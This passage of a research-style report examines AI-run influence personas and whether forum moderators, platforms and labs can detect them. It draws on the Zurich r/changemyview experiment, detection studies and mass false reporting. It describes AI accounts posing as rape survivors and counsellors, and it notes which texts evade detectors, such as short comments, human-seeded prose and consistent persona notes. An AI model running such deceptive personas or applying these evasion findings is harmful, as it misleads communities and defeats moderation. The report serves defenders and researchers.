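Outsiders may be better at finding operations that use AI only for office work, because they can see the newspaper or radio station at their centre. Or outsiders may notice operations later, once something is public. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. The pattern also depends on the Russian state media desks having no grade, because Anthropic found those itself and some of their text went out on RT.

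All three leads came from professional investigators. These cases show that passing information between organisations can work, but not that a moderator's message would get the same attention.

### Missing cases and generous grades

A count of published cases cannot include operations that nobody caught, so the table would look the same even if moderators, platforms and labs were all missing patient personas in small groups.

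Readers also cannot tell where "internal" work began. An Anthropic investigator might have started with a newspaper story that began with a complaint from a Facebook Group.

The companies also grade their own cases, sometimes inconsistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. That sounds more like Category Two by Nimmo's definition. Anthropic graded the exiled Iranian group Category Two, even though it had satellite television and shortwave radio, because the group was using its own outlets.

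OpenAI acknowledges one such doubt. It graded "Sneer Review" at the low end of Category Three, assuming the operation's likes and views were real, and said it would lower the grade if they turned out to be fake. A company has reasons to grade an operation too high or too low, since a high grade makes the ban look important and a low one makes it look prompt.

### How operations reached the top grades

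All three Category Four operations in the table reached that category through news sites or radio. The Latin American campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 reached Category Five the same way, after press reports about a school event in Peru. Subreddit moderators do not monitor outlets such as FM radio in Bangui or review opinion pieces for a newspaper in Ghana.

That is partly because, on this scale, an operation that stays in online communities can't reach Category Four, however many members it wins over. The grades therefore aren't evidence that operations in forums matter less.

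Editors are the nearest thing to moderators in these cases. A search for Manuel Godsin's doctorate would have given an editor good reason to refuse the articles. Editors at the Ghanaian site that published one of them could also have noticed that the text was garbled where somebody had deleted the em-dashes without repairing the sentences.

Ordinary readers also had a chance to notice the operation described in "Trolling Stone". Its accounts defended the alleged cult leader in comments on Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music. Someone replied "eh????" to one of these comments under a post about the magazine's cover artist. One of the operation's Facebook Pages, El Horizonte, claimed an editorial address in Argentina, but any visitor could open its details and see that it had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

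Shared detection would therefore have to include publications' editors and comment moderators. A network of only labs, platforms and forum moderators would have no one at the publications where these operations broke out.

### What a missed operation costs

Missing an operation matters less if it persuades hardly anyone. The best recent test of covert AI persuasion suggests its effects are usually small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people from three US states used a chatbot the researchers had built to resemble commercial ones.

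After participants had used the normal version for four weeks, the researchers gave some of them a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

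The hidden instructions moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect of the hidden instructions was detectable but about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The covert chatbot found few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Repetition didn't seem to help. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but didn't change their minds more.

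Velez and colleagues tested a company's own chatbot, not fake people in a community. The contractor's personas would face some of the same difficulty, since a persona who keeps bringing up the naval agreement in unrelated threads will soon annoy people. But personas, unlike a single chatbot, can agree with each other in public. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions more from what their peers seem to think than from evidence, so a dozen invented neighbours might be more persuasive than one chatbot.

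A persona can also start a private conversation. In the exiled Iranian group's operation, the operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. These exchanges are closer to the open conversation in the experiment, although the experiment's participants had agreed to discuss a set topic and knew they were talking to a chatbot.

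Sceptics can point to Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues, who are among the more worried researchers, report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that people ran it by hand, within limits of cost and speed that AI could remove. Their point about AI is a forecast, and most of the operations in the table used AI and still struggled to find an audience.

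Velez and colleagues point out that small effects can still decide a close vote. Suppose 50,000 people vote in the port city's referendum, 5,000 of them belong to the Facebook Group, and the personas shift the Group's vote by 1 percentage point. That switches 50 votes and changes the margin by 100, or 0.2% of the total. A change that small would decide very few referendums, but a contractor might choose this one because the polls are close.

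Measuring average changes in opinion also misses harm to particular people. The exiled Iranian group's operators sorted people inside Iran by city, political views and arrest history, and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of them. "Sneer Review" spread a video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film, which would have harmed her even if it changed nobody's vote. OpenAI found that the operation had written 220 comments for the video. TikTok showed 199 in total, so the operation probably produced most of the apparent outrage itself.

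## Whether moderators can recognise AI-run accounts

The companies do not credit a moderator with the first signal in any of the 2026 cases, so it remains unclear whether moderators can recognise AI-run accounts at all. University researchers came closest to testing this when they put AI accounts in a large forum.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a subreddit that had about 3.8 million members. Users there post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider it, so the researchers could use deltas to measure persuasion. The subreddit bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers asked neither its moderators nor Reddit for permission.

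The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a largely automated process. A model first discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods. In the "generic" method, the AI models saw only the post. In the "personalised" method, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" method used a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had earned deltas.

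For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and an AI judge compared them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

Many of the replies included invented personal histories. The moderators' announcement, kept in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. The Decoder reports that another posed as a surrogate mother. It also reports that the researchers, in their instructions, falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

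The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts, but its results exclude 583 posts that later disappeared. Among the other 478, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%. Ordinary top-level comments earned one about 3% of the time. Guessing people's personal details made almost no difference, and imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive.

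These percentages probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments over the whole experiment, or about 8%. The human comparison presumably includes plenty of hasty replies, whereas each AI reply had been ranked first out of 16 candidates. People on r/changemyview have also asked others to argue with them, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when a persona argues with people in a neighbourhood group who haven't asked for a debate.

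### Who noticed the accounts

Logan MacGregor, a new moderator, was going through the team's messages early on 17 March 2025 when he found one from the researchers. He told the podcast Community Signal that one of the team's first questions was whether the message was real.

The researchers' draft says that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. But MacGregor recalls that, while he was still an ordinary member, he noticed an account that kept turning up in the same discussions as him. He decided it was a bot and suspected a foreign government was running it, although its comments made no sense as part of a foreign influence campaign. He told this story after learning of the experiment, so hindsight may have made him sound more certain than he was. If he remembers correctly, though, a member did recognise one of the AI-run accounts but didn't report it.

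MacGregor doubts the moderators would have had time to investigate a report anyway. They had recruited him partly because they were struggling to keep up with members' reports.

Reddit's own systems did better. The researchers started with 34 accounts, and Ho reports that Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could keep posting but nobody else saw the posts. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit hasn't explained how it identified them. It may not have been from the writing, since a new account that immediately starts posting long comments can look like spam whoever writes them.

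Catching the accounts didn't alert Reddit to the experiment. The company learned of it only after it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators' shock suggests that nobody had warned them about the 21 accounts either.

The other 13 accounts kept posting. According to the researchers, together they made 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that averaged about 7,000, or roughly 0.2% of what the moderators had to oversee.

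OpenAI and Anthropic also had a chance to notice, because the researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. There is no public sign that either company did. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had consented, which might have reassured anyone at either company who read them.

The experiment was a small academic test in one forum, and its accounts differed from those of a political operation in ways that made them harder to spot. An archive contains 1,532 of the comments, spread across 1,515 discussions, so two of the accounts rarely appeared in the same one. The accounts also argued against whatever each poster believed, so they shared no cause that a moderator could notice. By contrast, the contractor's forty personas in the port city would all oppose the same naval agreement in the same Facebook Group.

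The moderators missed all 13 accounts, but that isn't a fair measure of their skill. MacGregor says the team constantly shuts down other bots, and nobody has counted how many it catches. However, a real operator could now use much better models than the researchers had in 2024 and, unlike the researchers, wouldn't write to the moderators afterwards.

### The ethics dispute

The moderators complained to the university and told their members about the experiment on 26 April. They asked for an apology and for the results to stay unpublished, because they feared publication would encourage other researchers to run experiments on the forum. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without deceiving anyone, by using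 a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions.

The researchers replied that they couldn't learn how people respond to hidden AI if those people knew about it. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they called the study low-risk and argued that malicious actors could already do the same thing for far worse reasons. The ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher. It also said the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

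Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said participants have to know about a study's risks even when they are low. Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers then apologised and agreed not to publish.

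MacGregor thinks the researchers meant well, though he says most of the moderators don't share that view. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask first. A team like theirs could agree to a test without knowing when it would start or which accounts were part of it, much as companies hire people to try to break into their computers. Members would still need some say, but the test would properly measure what moderators catch.

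### How well people recognise AI text

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI, and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news texts and couldn't reliably tell human writing from the output of six AI models.

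People tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the AI-altered ones, rising to 48.9% for those altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A moderator with the same tendency would miss many AI-run accounts but accuse relatively few real members.

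Truthful AI text seems especially hard to identify. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of AI-written fake news 58.6% of the time, but did so for truthful AI text only 44.6% of the time. The study used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. An AI-run account that spends its first months posting ordinary, accurate remarks therefore gives readers fewer clues. Readers can also misjudge a whole thread. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) compared AI conversations with real Reddit ones and concluded that models can generate realistic discussions among several users.

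People who use AI a lot are far better at recognising AI text than people who don't. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired annotators to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by AI. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. They beat most of the detection software in the study, even when the AI text had been paraphrased to disguise it.

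That result suggests moderators could do better by asking several members who use chatbots every day to read the same suspicious posts. But Russell and colleagues tested whole articles and models from 2024, and few forum comments are as long as an article. Having five people read each post would also take a lot of volunteer time, and tired readers do worse. In the study by Loth and colleagues, accuracy fell after about 30 judgments in a row, and a busy moderation queue is much longer than that.

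Communities that set out to find AI can also become too suspicious. Members of r/RealOrAI vote on whether pictures and videos are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared their verdicts with the known answers for 285 posts and found them right 72.3% of the time. They wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. The odds of a false accusation rose by about 16% a month during the year studied. Judging pictures is a different skill from judging comments, but a forum that has just discovered bots among its members could easily become too suspicious as well.

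### How well software recognises it

Moderators no longer have good reason to distrust AI detectors on long texts, as they did in 2023. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current AI models a simple prompt and 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, a specialised detector. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

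The models were weaker when a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose. On a smaller sample, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, detected 81% of these texts. Many operators use AI this way because they already know what they want to say. The models also flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of very recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of those articles may have come from AI.

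Price is less of an obstacle to automated detection than it used to be. Using GPT-6.1 Sol as a detector cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so checking all 7,000 daily posts on r/changemyview might cost around $190 a day. Reddit could easily afford that, but it is expensive for volunteer moderators, who would do better to check only accounts they already suspect.

The bigger problem is that social media messages are often much shorter than the documents Desai and colleagues used, which averaged 751 words. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on messages averaging 136 characters. Two open-weight models wrote them by imitating real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. Existing detectors rated a random AI message as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one 60–70% of the time, compared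 with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on the study's own messages reached 96–97%, but even the best managed only about 72% on messages from real AI-powered bots on Twitter. A detector that works well on one operation may therefore do badly on the next.

Neither study settles how well the newest models can tell whether a two-line reply is AI-written, because Trokhymovych and colleagues didn't use the strongest current models as detectors and Desai and colleagues didn't concentrate on short comments. Researchers who count AI text on Reddit often leave out short texts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), for example, considers only texts of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

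The Zurich comments had a median length of 226 words, long enough that today's detection software would probably catch many of them. A two-sentence complaint about the ferry from an AI-run account posing as a docker's widow would be much harder to catch.

Moderators also need to know what a detector's label means. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labelled pre-ChatGPT essays "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the two detectors disagreed about 118 of 1,000 news articles, most of which GPTZero labelled human-written and Pangram labelled AI.

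*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither detector wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. In a forum with 10,000 genuine members, that rate would mean 150 false accusations.

Some people may also be wrongly flagged more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector, built to recognise GPT-2, on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. The gap is small and newer detectors may not share it, but someone whose normal style triggers a detector will have to defend themselves repeatedly.

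Current models can sometimes also identify which lab's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right lab for 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A moderator could use this to decide which lab to contact. It is less useful if the operator uses another company's model, because accuracy for the eight other labs was 35% at best, and the models usually attributed text from the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude.

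The same ability can expose genuine members. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. A moderator who pastes a suspicious comment into the model could accidentally unmask a regular member who had opened a second account to write about an abusive partner.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Moderators who check accounts face the same problem as a lab that filters its users, because genuine people far outnumber operators. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 50 of them run by an operation. A first check catches 70% of the operation's accounts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. The moderators then run a second check on the flagged accounts. It catches 60% of the operation's accounts in that group and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones.

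| Stage | Operation's accounts | Genuine accounts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 9,950 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 35 | About 498 | Under 7% |
| Flagged by both checks | 21 | About 5 | About 81% |

If the moderators banned everyone the first check flagged, they would lose about 14 real members for every persona. Reviewing all 533 flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take almost 90 hours. The second check solves most of this problem, but the two checks together miss 29 of the 50 personas. That may be acceptable if the platform follows up by looking for accounts connected to the 21 personas that were caught.

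The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Two detectors that both judge writing style would not be independent.

Moderators also see many comments from the same account, which gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human comments, and its mistakes are independent, a genuine member with 20 comments has an 18% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰). One flag in a long history is therefore very weak evidence that an account is AI-run. Averaging the scores of all an account's messages, as Trokhymovych and colleagues did, is a fairer way to judge the account.

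### AI text is not proof of an operation

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not distinguish an influence operation's personas from genuine members who write with AI. If 10% of the forum's genuine members used AI to write, the detector would flag those 995 people along with the 50 personas, and fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts would belong to the operation.

Some members use AI only to correct their English. Others use it to attract more readers, and *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) suggests that this may work. A moderator therefore needs evidence beyond AI-written text before calling an account part of an influence operation.

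One kind of evidence is a life story that contradicts itself. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of the Zurich accounts and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity or experience, or about 20 comments per account. The Zurich researchers' description of their system includes no step for remembering an account's earlier claims about itself, so contradictions were likely. Better prose wouldn't hide them, but an operator could avoid them by keeping notes on each persona.

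Looking at many comments together can also reveal similarities that aren't visible in any single comment. Half of the Zurich comments were between 200 and 256 words long, while people's comments usually vary much more in length. Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly all the AI comments appealed to some kind of authority, such as a study or personal experience, whereas earlier research found that most human counter-arguments on the forum did not. About 93% of the AI comments contained disagreement or correction, but this is less striking because r/changemyview requires top-level replies to challenge the post. Jaidka and Ahmed didn't compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

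Moderators can also see when accounts post. An account that regularly produces a polished 200-word reply within minutes, at all hours and on any subject, deserves a closer look. So does an account that was silent for years and suddenly starts posting about a naval agreement. Neither pattern is proof, since some people write quickly and post at odd hours. An operator can also slow down an account's replies, but each persona can then join fewer discussions.

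Checking where content came from is probably underused. In r/RealOrAI, Elmas found that about 70% of the comments giving reasons relied on how a picture or video looked or sounded, while only 4% traced it to its source. Source evidence appeared about four times as often in summaries of the community's arguments as in the comments, which suggests that members found it useful once someone had traced the source. A moderator can investigate a persona in the same way, by checking whether its profile picture appears elsewhere or whether the employer it mentions exists.

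## What happens to a warning after a moderator sends it

Suppose a moderator of a port city's Facebook Group finds a supposed widow's profile picture on a stock-photo site. The widow is one of 40 personas run from the same phone, but only Meta can see that connection. The moderator can remove her from the Group in seconds, but the other 39 personas remain. The discovery becomes an early warning only if it reaches somebody at Meta who looks beyond that one account.

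Most public evidence about this step concerns reports of harassment, hate speech and terrorism. Moderators who suspect an influence operation presumably have to use much the same channels.

### Reporting to Reddit

*Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 threads from two subreddits where moderators ask each other and Reddit's staff for help. The threads date from 2022 or earlier. They also overrepresent problems that moderators couldn't solve alone, so they are better evidence of how reporting fails than of how often it fails.

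Moderators could press the report button under a post, fill in a separate form, send a request through Reddit's help pages, or message the staff through r/ModSupport. Many weren't sure which to use. They had to choose a category, such as spam or harassment, and some complained that they couldn't add context. This is a serious problem when reporting influence operations, because the evidence may be that six accounts joined on the same day and always praise each other. A reviewer who saw only one of their posts would find nothing wrong with it.

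The categories could also mislead moderators. "Report abuse" was for reporting people who misuse the report button, but one moderator took it as an instruction to report abuse and accidentally reported a colleague, whom Reddit then suspended.

According to Tabassum and colleagues, Reddit didn't accept images as evidence because people can edit them. But the accused can also edit or delete their posts, and the report form returned an error for accounts that no longer existed. The undated *Reddit Safety Guide* from Right To Be, an anti-harassment charity, says instead that Reddit accepts screenshots once it has authenticated them. Reddit may have changed its rule, or the rule may differ between its reporting channels.

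Moderators didn't know who read their reports. Some guessed that contractors abroad did, and others guessed that a badly designed bot did. They usually received a standard message saying that Reddit had investigated and taken action, but not what action. Right To Be says Reddit tries to respond within 24 hours but may take a few days. One moderator of a mental health subreddit had waited more than 72 hours for an answer about a user who was encouraging others to harm themselves.

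*Antisemitism on Reddit*, by the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes a similar experience. The ADL interviewed six moderators of Jewish subreddits in March 2024. One had reported harassment and received an automated message saying there was none. The moderator appealed, waited a week for a reply and never learned the outcome.

Some moderators in the threads complained that when they reported a user more than once, Reddit often looked at only the first report. In an influence operation, this could make Reddit miss important evidence, since the second report might link the user to another account. Reddit searches for coordinated accounts across the whole site, but it isn't clear whether a moderator's report can start such a search.

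### Facebook Groups and Discord

Meta says on its security pages that it takes down whole adversarial networks because removing accounts piecemeal makes it easier for operators to return. This helps the port city only if the moderator's report reaches the investigators who do that work. A reviewer who judges the widow's comment about the ferry on its own will find nothing wrong with it.

Meta has also had fewer people to read reports. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, records in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025) that Meta's trust-and-safety staff, not counting engineers and content moderators, shrank by 27.8% between March and December 2023. The number of contracted content moderators fell by 10.6%.

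Discord, a chat service, also relies partly on volunteers to moderate its communities. In 2023 the regulator eSafety found that neither Discord nor the streaming service Twitch automatically told its professional safety staff when a volunteer discovered child sexual abuse material, according to a release carried by Medianet (2023). The regulator later found a similar gap at Reddit, Facebook and Telegram when volunteers removed accounts for terrorist or violent extremist material. If a moderator bans a suspected persona without reporting it, the company's staff may therefore not find out.

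Discord does look for related accounts in some cases, such as when it has banned someone for child sexual exploitation, according to eSafety's *Periodic reporting series on CSEA and sexual extortion* (2025). If signals strongly suggest that a new account belongs to a banned person, Discord can ban it automatically. In less certain cases, staff use the signals to investigate, and Discord can require a phone check. The same methods could link an operator's personas, but a company has less reason to use them on a polite account that has broken no serious law.

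### How long companies take

The table gives median response times that companies reported to eSafety. The figures for child abuse material come from the 2023 release, and those for terrorism mostly cover April 2023 to February 2024.

| Where | Type of report | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Twitch | Child sexual abuse material | 8 minutes |
| Private Facebook Groups | Terrorism and violent extremism | 2 hours |
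| Public Facebook Groups | Terrorism and violent extremism | 2.5 hours |
| Discord direct messages | Child sexual abuse material | 13 hours |
| Telegram groups and channels | Terrorism and violent extremism | 15 hours |
| Public subreddits | Terrorism and violent extremism | 31.3 hours |

The companies measured these times differently, which may explain some of the gap between Facebook and Reddit. Reddit counted from the user's report until staff closed the case, and included only reports that had reached a specialist terrorism queue. Meta started counting when its system created a review task, and included only content that broke its rules.

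None of these figures covers influence operations, which probably take longer to review. A reviewer can often recognise a terrorist video at a glance, but has to compare many accounts to confirm that a persona belongs to a network.

The figures also don't show how often a report led to action, which some services do publish. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), a transparency report from a social app, lists 675,077 user reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia over six months. They led to 475,876 enforcement actions, and the average case took 31 minutes. But a high action rate isn't necessarily good, because a platform that acted on every report, including false ones, would have the highest rate.

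Poor replies are also common outside Reddit. The consultancy KPMG tallied the 2024/2025 audits that EU law requires of large platforms. In 43% of them, auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the platform promptly told people what it had decided and how to challenge it.

### Reporting to an AI lab

At least one AI lab accepts reports from the public about what its model produces. Google told eSafety that in eleven months it received 258 user reports of suspected terrorist or extremist material made by its AI model Gemini, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. It couldn't say how many of these reports it had confirmed.

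A moderator has a harder case to make because a comment in a Facebook Group doesn't show which model wrote it. The most useful warning would include the comment's exact text and the time it appeared, which a lab could compare with its own records.

A lab would also have to be careful about what it reveals in its reply. Someone could submit an anonymous post and ask whether a particular customer, their former partner, wrote it. The lab could investigate and reply only that it had received the report. That would protect the customer, but an honest moderator would learn no more than from one of Reddit's standard messages.

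### False reports as a weapon

ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement with a plan against Japan's prime minister. The same user described using platforms' reporting systems against Chinese dissidents.

One target was Hui Bo, who posts on X. The user claimed that operators had posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked Hui into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports against Hui's answers. The user also claimed they had made dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find a fake. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether anyone had sent the reports, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account by 29 November 2025 and that accounts with Hui's name and picture filled the top search results.

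The restriction doesn't prove that the reports worked. X may have acted for another reason, or Hui's angry replies may really have broken its rules, as the provocation was intended to achieve. A reviewer who reads only the reported reply won't see that it was provoked.

The user described a second campaign, against a pro-Taiwan account on X. More than 50 fake accounts allegedly posted hostile comments, sent the owner terrorist images and filed false reports. The user suggested that some of these reports included AI-generated "screenshots". In another update, a security official said operators had forged documents from a US county court and shown them to a platform to get content removed. The official added that the attempt was unfinished but promising.

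OpenAI could match some of the user's other claims to public posts, including a fake obituary for a living dissident, but reports to platforms are private, so only the platforms could check whether they had received the screenshots or the court papers. Both Hui's account and the pro-Taiwan account were still active at the end of November, so if the operators wanted them completely removed, they had failed.

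Other cases confirm that people organise false reports. Meta (2021) removed a network in Vietnam that had submitted hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* describes how the attackers copied a target's account and used the copy to report the real person as an impostor. Earlier that year Facebook had removed a Vietnamese group called "E47", whose members reported posts they disliked, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld.

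Meta's policy is to remove any mass-reporting network it finds. But the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so a search for obviously fake accounts could have missed much of it. Mass reporting isn't among the five main subjects of Meta's August 2026 threat report, so outsiders have little idea how often Meta now enforces the policy.

Meta still acts on some false reports. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes a page whose managers were threatened with losing it unless they deleted certain posts. Within two days, about seven posts received false copyright claims. Meta accepted the claims, removed the posts and then suspended the page. Another group, Network 71, publicly admitted to a false report that led Facebook to remove activist groups.

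A language model can, with little effort, word a thousand complaints differently, so reviewers can no longer count on copied text to show that the complaints come from one source.

### When moderators become the target

An operator can use false reports to stop a moderator from investigating. If each of the contractor's forty accounts reported 25 old comments in the Group, the moderator would have 1,000 items to clear. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than eight hours, and the moderator could easily miss a report about the widow.

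Moderators of Jewish subreddits told ADL that they receive abusive reports in bulk. One user might report every comment on a post from six months ago. Reddit lets moderators flag such reports as abuse, but flagging hundreds of them takes so long that moderators give up.

Reporting can also get moderators punished. One of the six said that Reddit had suspended their account for reporting what they "earnestly thought was antisemitism" in other subreddits. They now share a "running list" of places where reporting is safe, because hostile moderators elsewhere might report them in return. Tabassum and colleagues quote a moderator who became nervous about reporting abuse after Reddit banned a colleague for doing so.

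Some attacks extend into moderators' private lives. After banning a user, a moderator of a local subreddit received a message that contained their phone number and family address and threatened a visit. Moderators in the study wanted Reddit to hide their identities when they deal with rule-breakers, and some already used separate accounts for moderating.

Attackers sometimes take over a moderator's account. SecurityWeek's *Accounts of Reddit Moderators Hijacked in Pro-Trump Hack* reports that hackers apparently targeted moderators who hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The hackers posted political messages in several subreddits and could remove moderators who had fewer rights than the hijacked accounts. An influence operator with the same access could quietly approve personas' posts and delete members' complaints about them.

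Automatically trusting every moderator is risky for a platform because some may have an agenda of their own. CEPA described subreddits where people with an anti-Ukraine agenda had apparently gained control, and users said moderators had banned them for objecting to pro-Russian rhetoric. Reddit didn't respond to CEPA's request for comment.

### The burden on volunteers

Moderators do all of this in their spare time. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreements between Reddit moderators, cites an estimate that their work is worth at least $3.4 million a year. At $20 an hour, that would be 170,000 hours a year, or about 466 hours a day.

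A single moderation team can have a heavy workload. The subreddits in ADL's interviews received an average of about 50 posts and 1,400 comments a day. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about four hours. Filters and members' reports reduce the amount moderators have to read, but one moderator said the work left no time to take part in the community.

Filters also don't spare moderators from upsetting material, since someone still has to check what AutoModerator has hidden. The moderators of Jewish subreddits had to remove footage that Hamas recorded during its attack on 7 October 2023. Big events also bring sudden surges in work. After a local mass shooting, moderators of one city's subreddit dealt with the tragedy and a wave of hostile outsiders at the same time. Reddit can lend experienced moderators at these times, but teams hesitate to accept them because newcomers don't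 know the community.

*Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on volunteer moderation in a Bangladeshi Facebook group, cites an earlier study that found conflict with fellow moderators was a bigger reason for quitting than abusive users. Suspected personas are likely to cause such conflict, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and one moderator may want to ban an account that another thinks belongs to a sincere member.

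AI-written material adds to moderators' work. The moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed in 2023 said that looking for signs of AI took time and often gave uncertain results. Some felt that clear rules had made AI content no worse than other unwanted posts. Models now write more convincingly, and detectors probably haven't improved enough to offset this for short comments.

### What better reporting would cost

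A platform can't investigate every suspicion in depth. Suppose moderators send it 1,000 reports of possible personas a day, and looking for related accounts takes 20 minutes per report. That is 333 hours of work a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If the platform could pick out the 100 most promising reports, four or five people could handle them. Most suspected accounts will be genuine, so the value of any reporting system depends heavily on how well it identifies the reports worth investigating.

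A structured form would help with sorting. It could ask for links to all the suspected accounts, when each one joined, and what connects them. The platform could save its own copy of every linked post when the report arrives, so that the accused couldn't edit away the evidence and moderators wouldn't need screenshots, which anyone can now fake. But in the threads that Tabassum and colleagues analysed, some moderators valued the lack of an edit history because it protects people who reveal too much about themselves and later delete it. Saving only reported posts, and erasing the copies after a month if no case is open, would limit the harm to those people. The form would take longer than pressing a button, so it should be optional.

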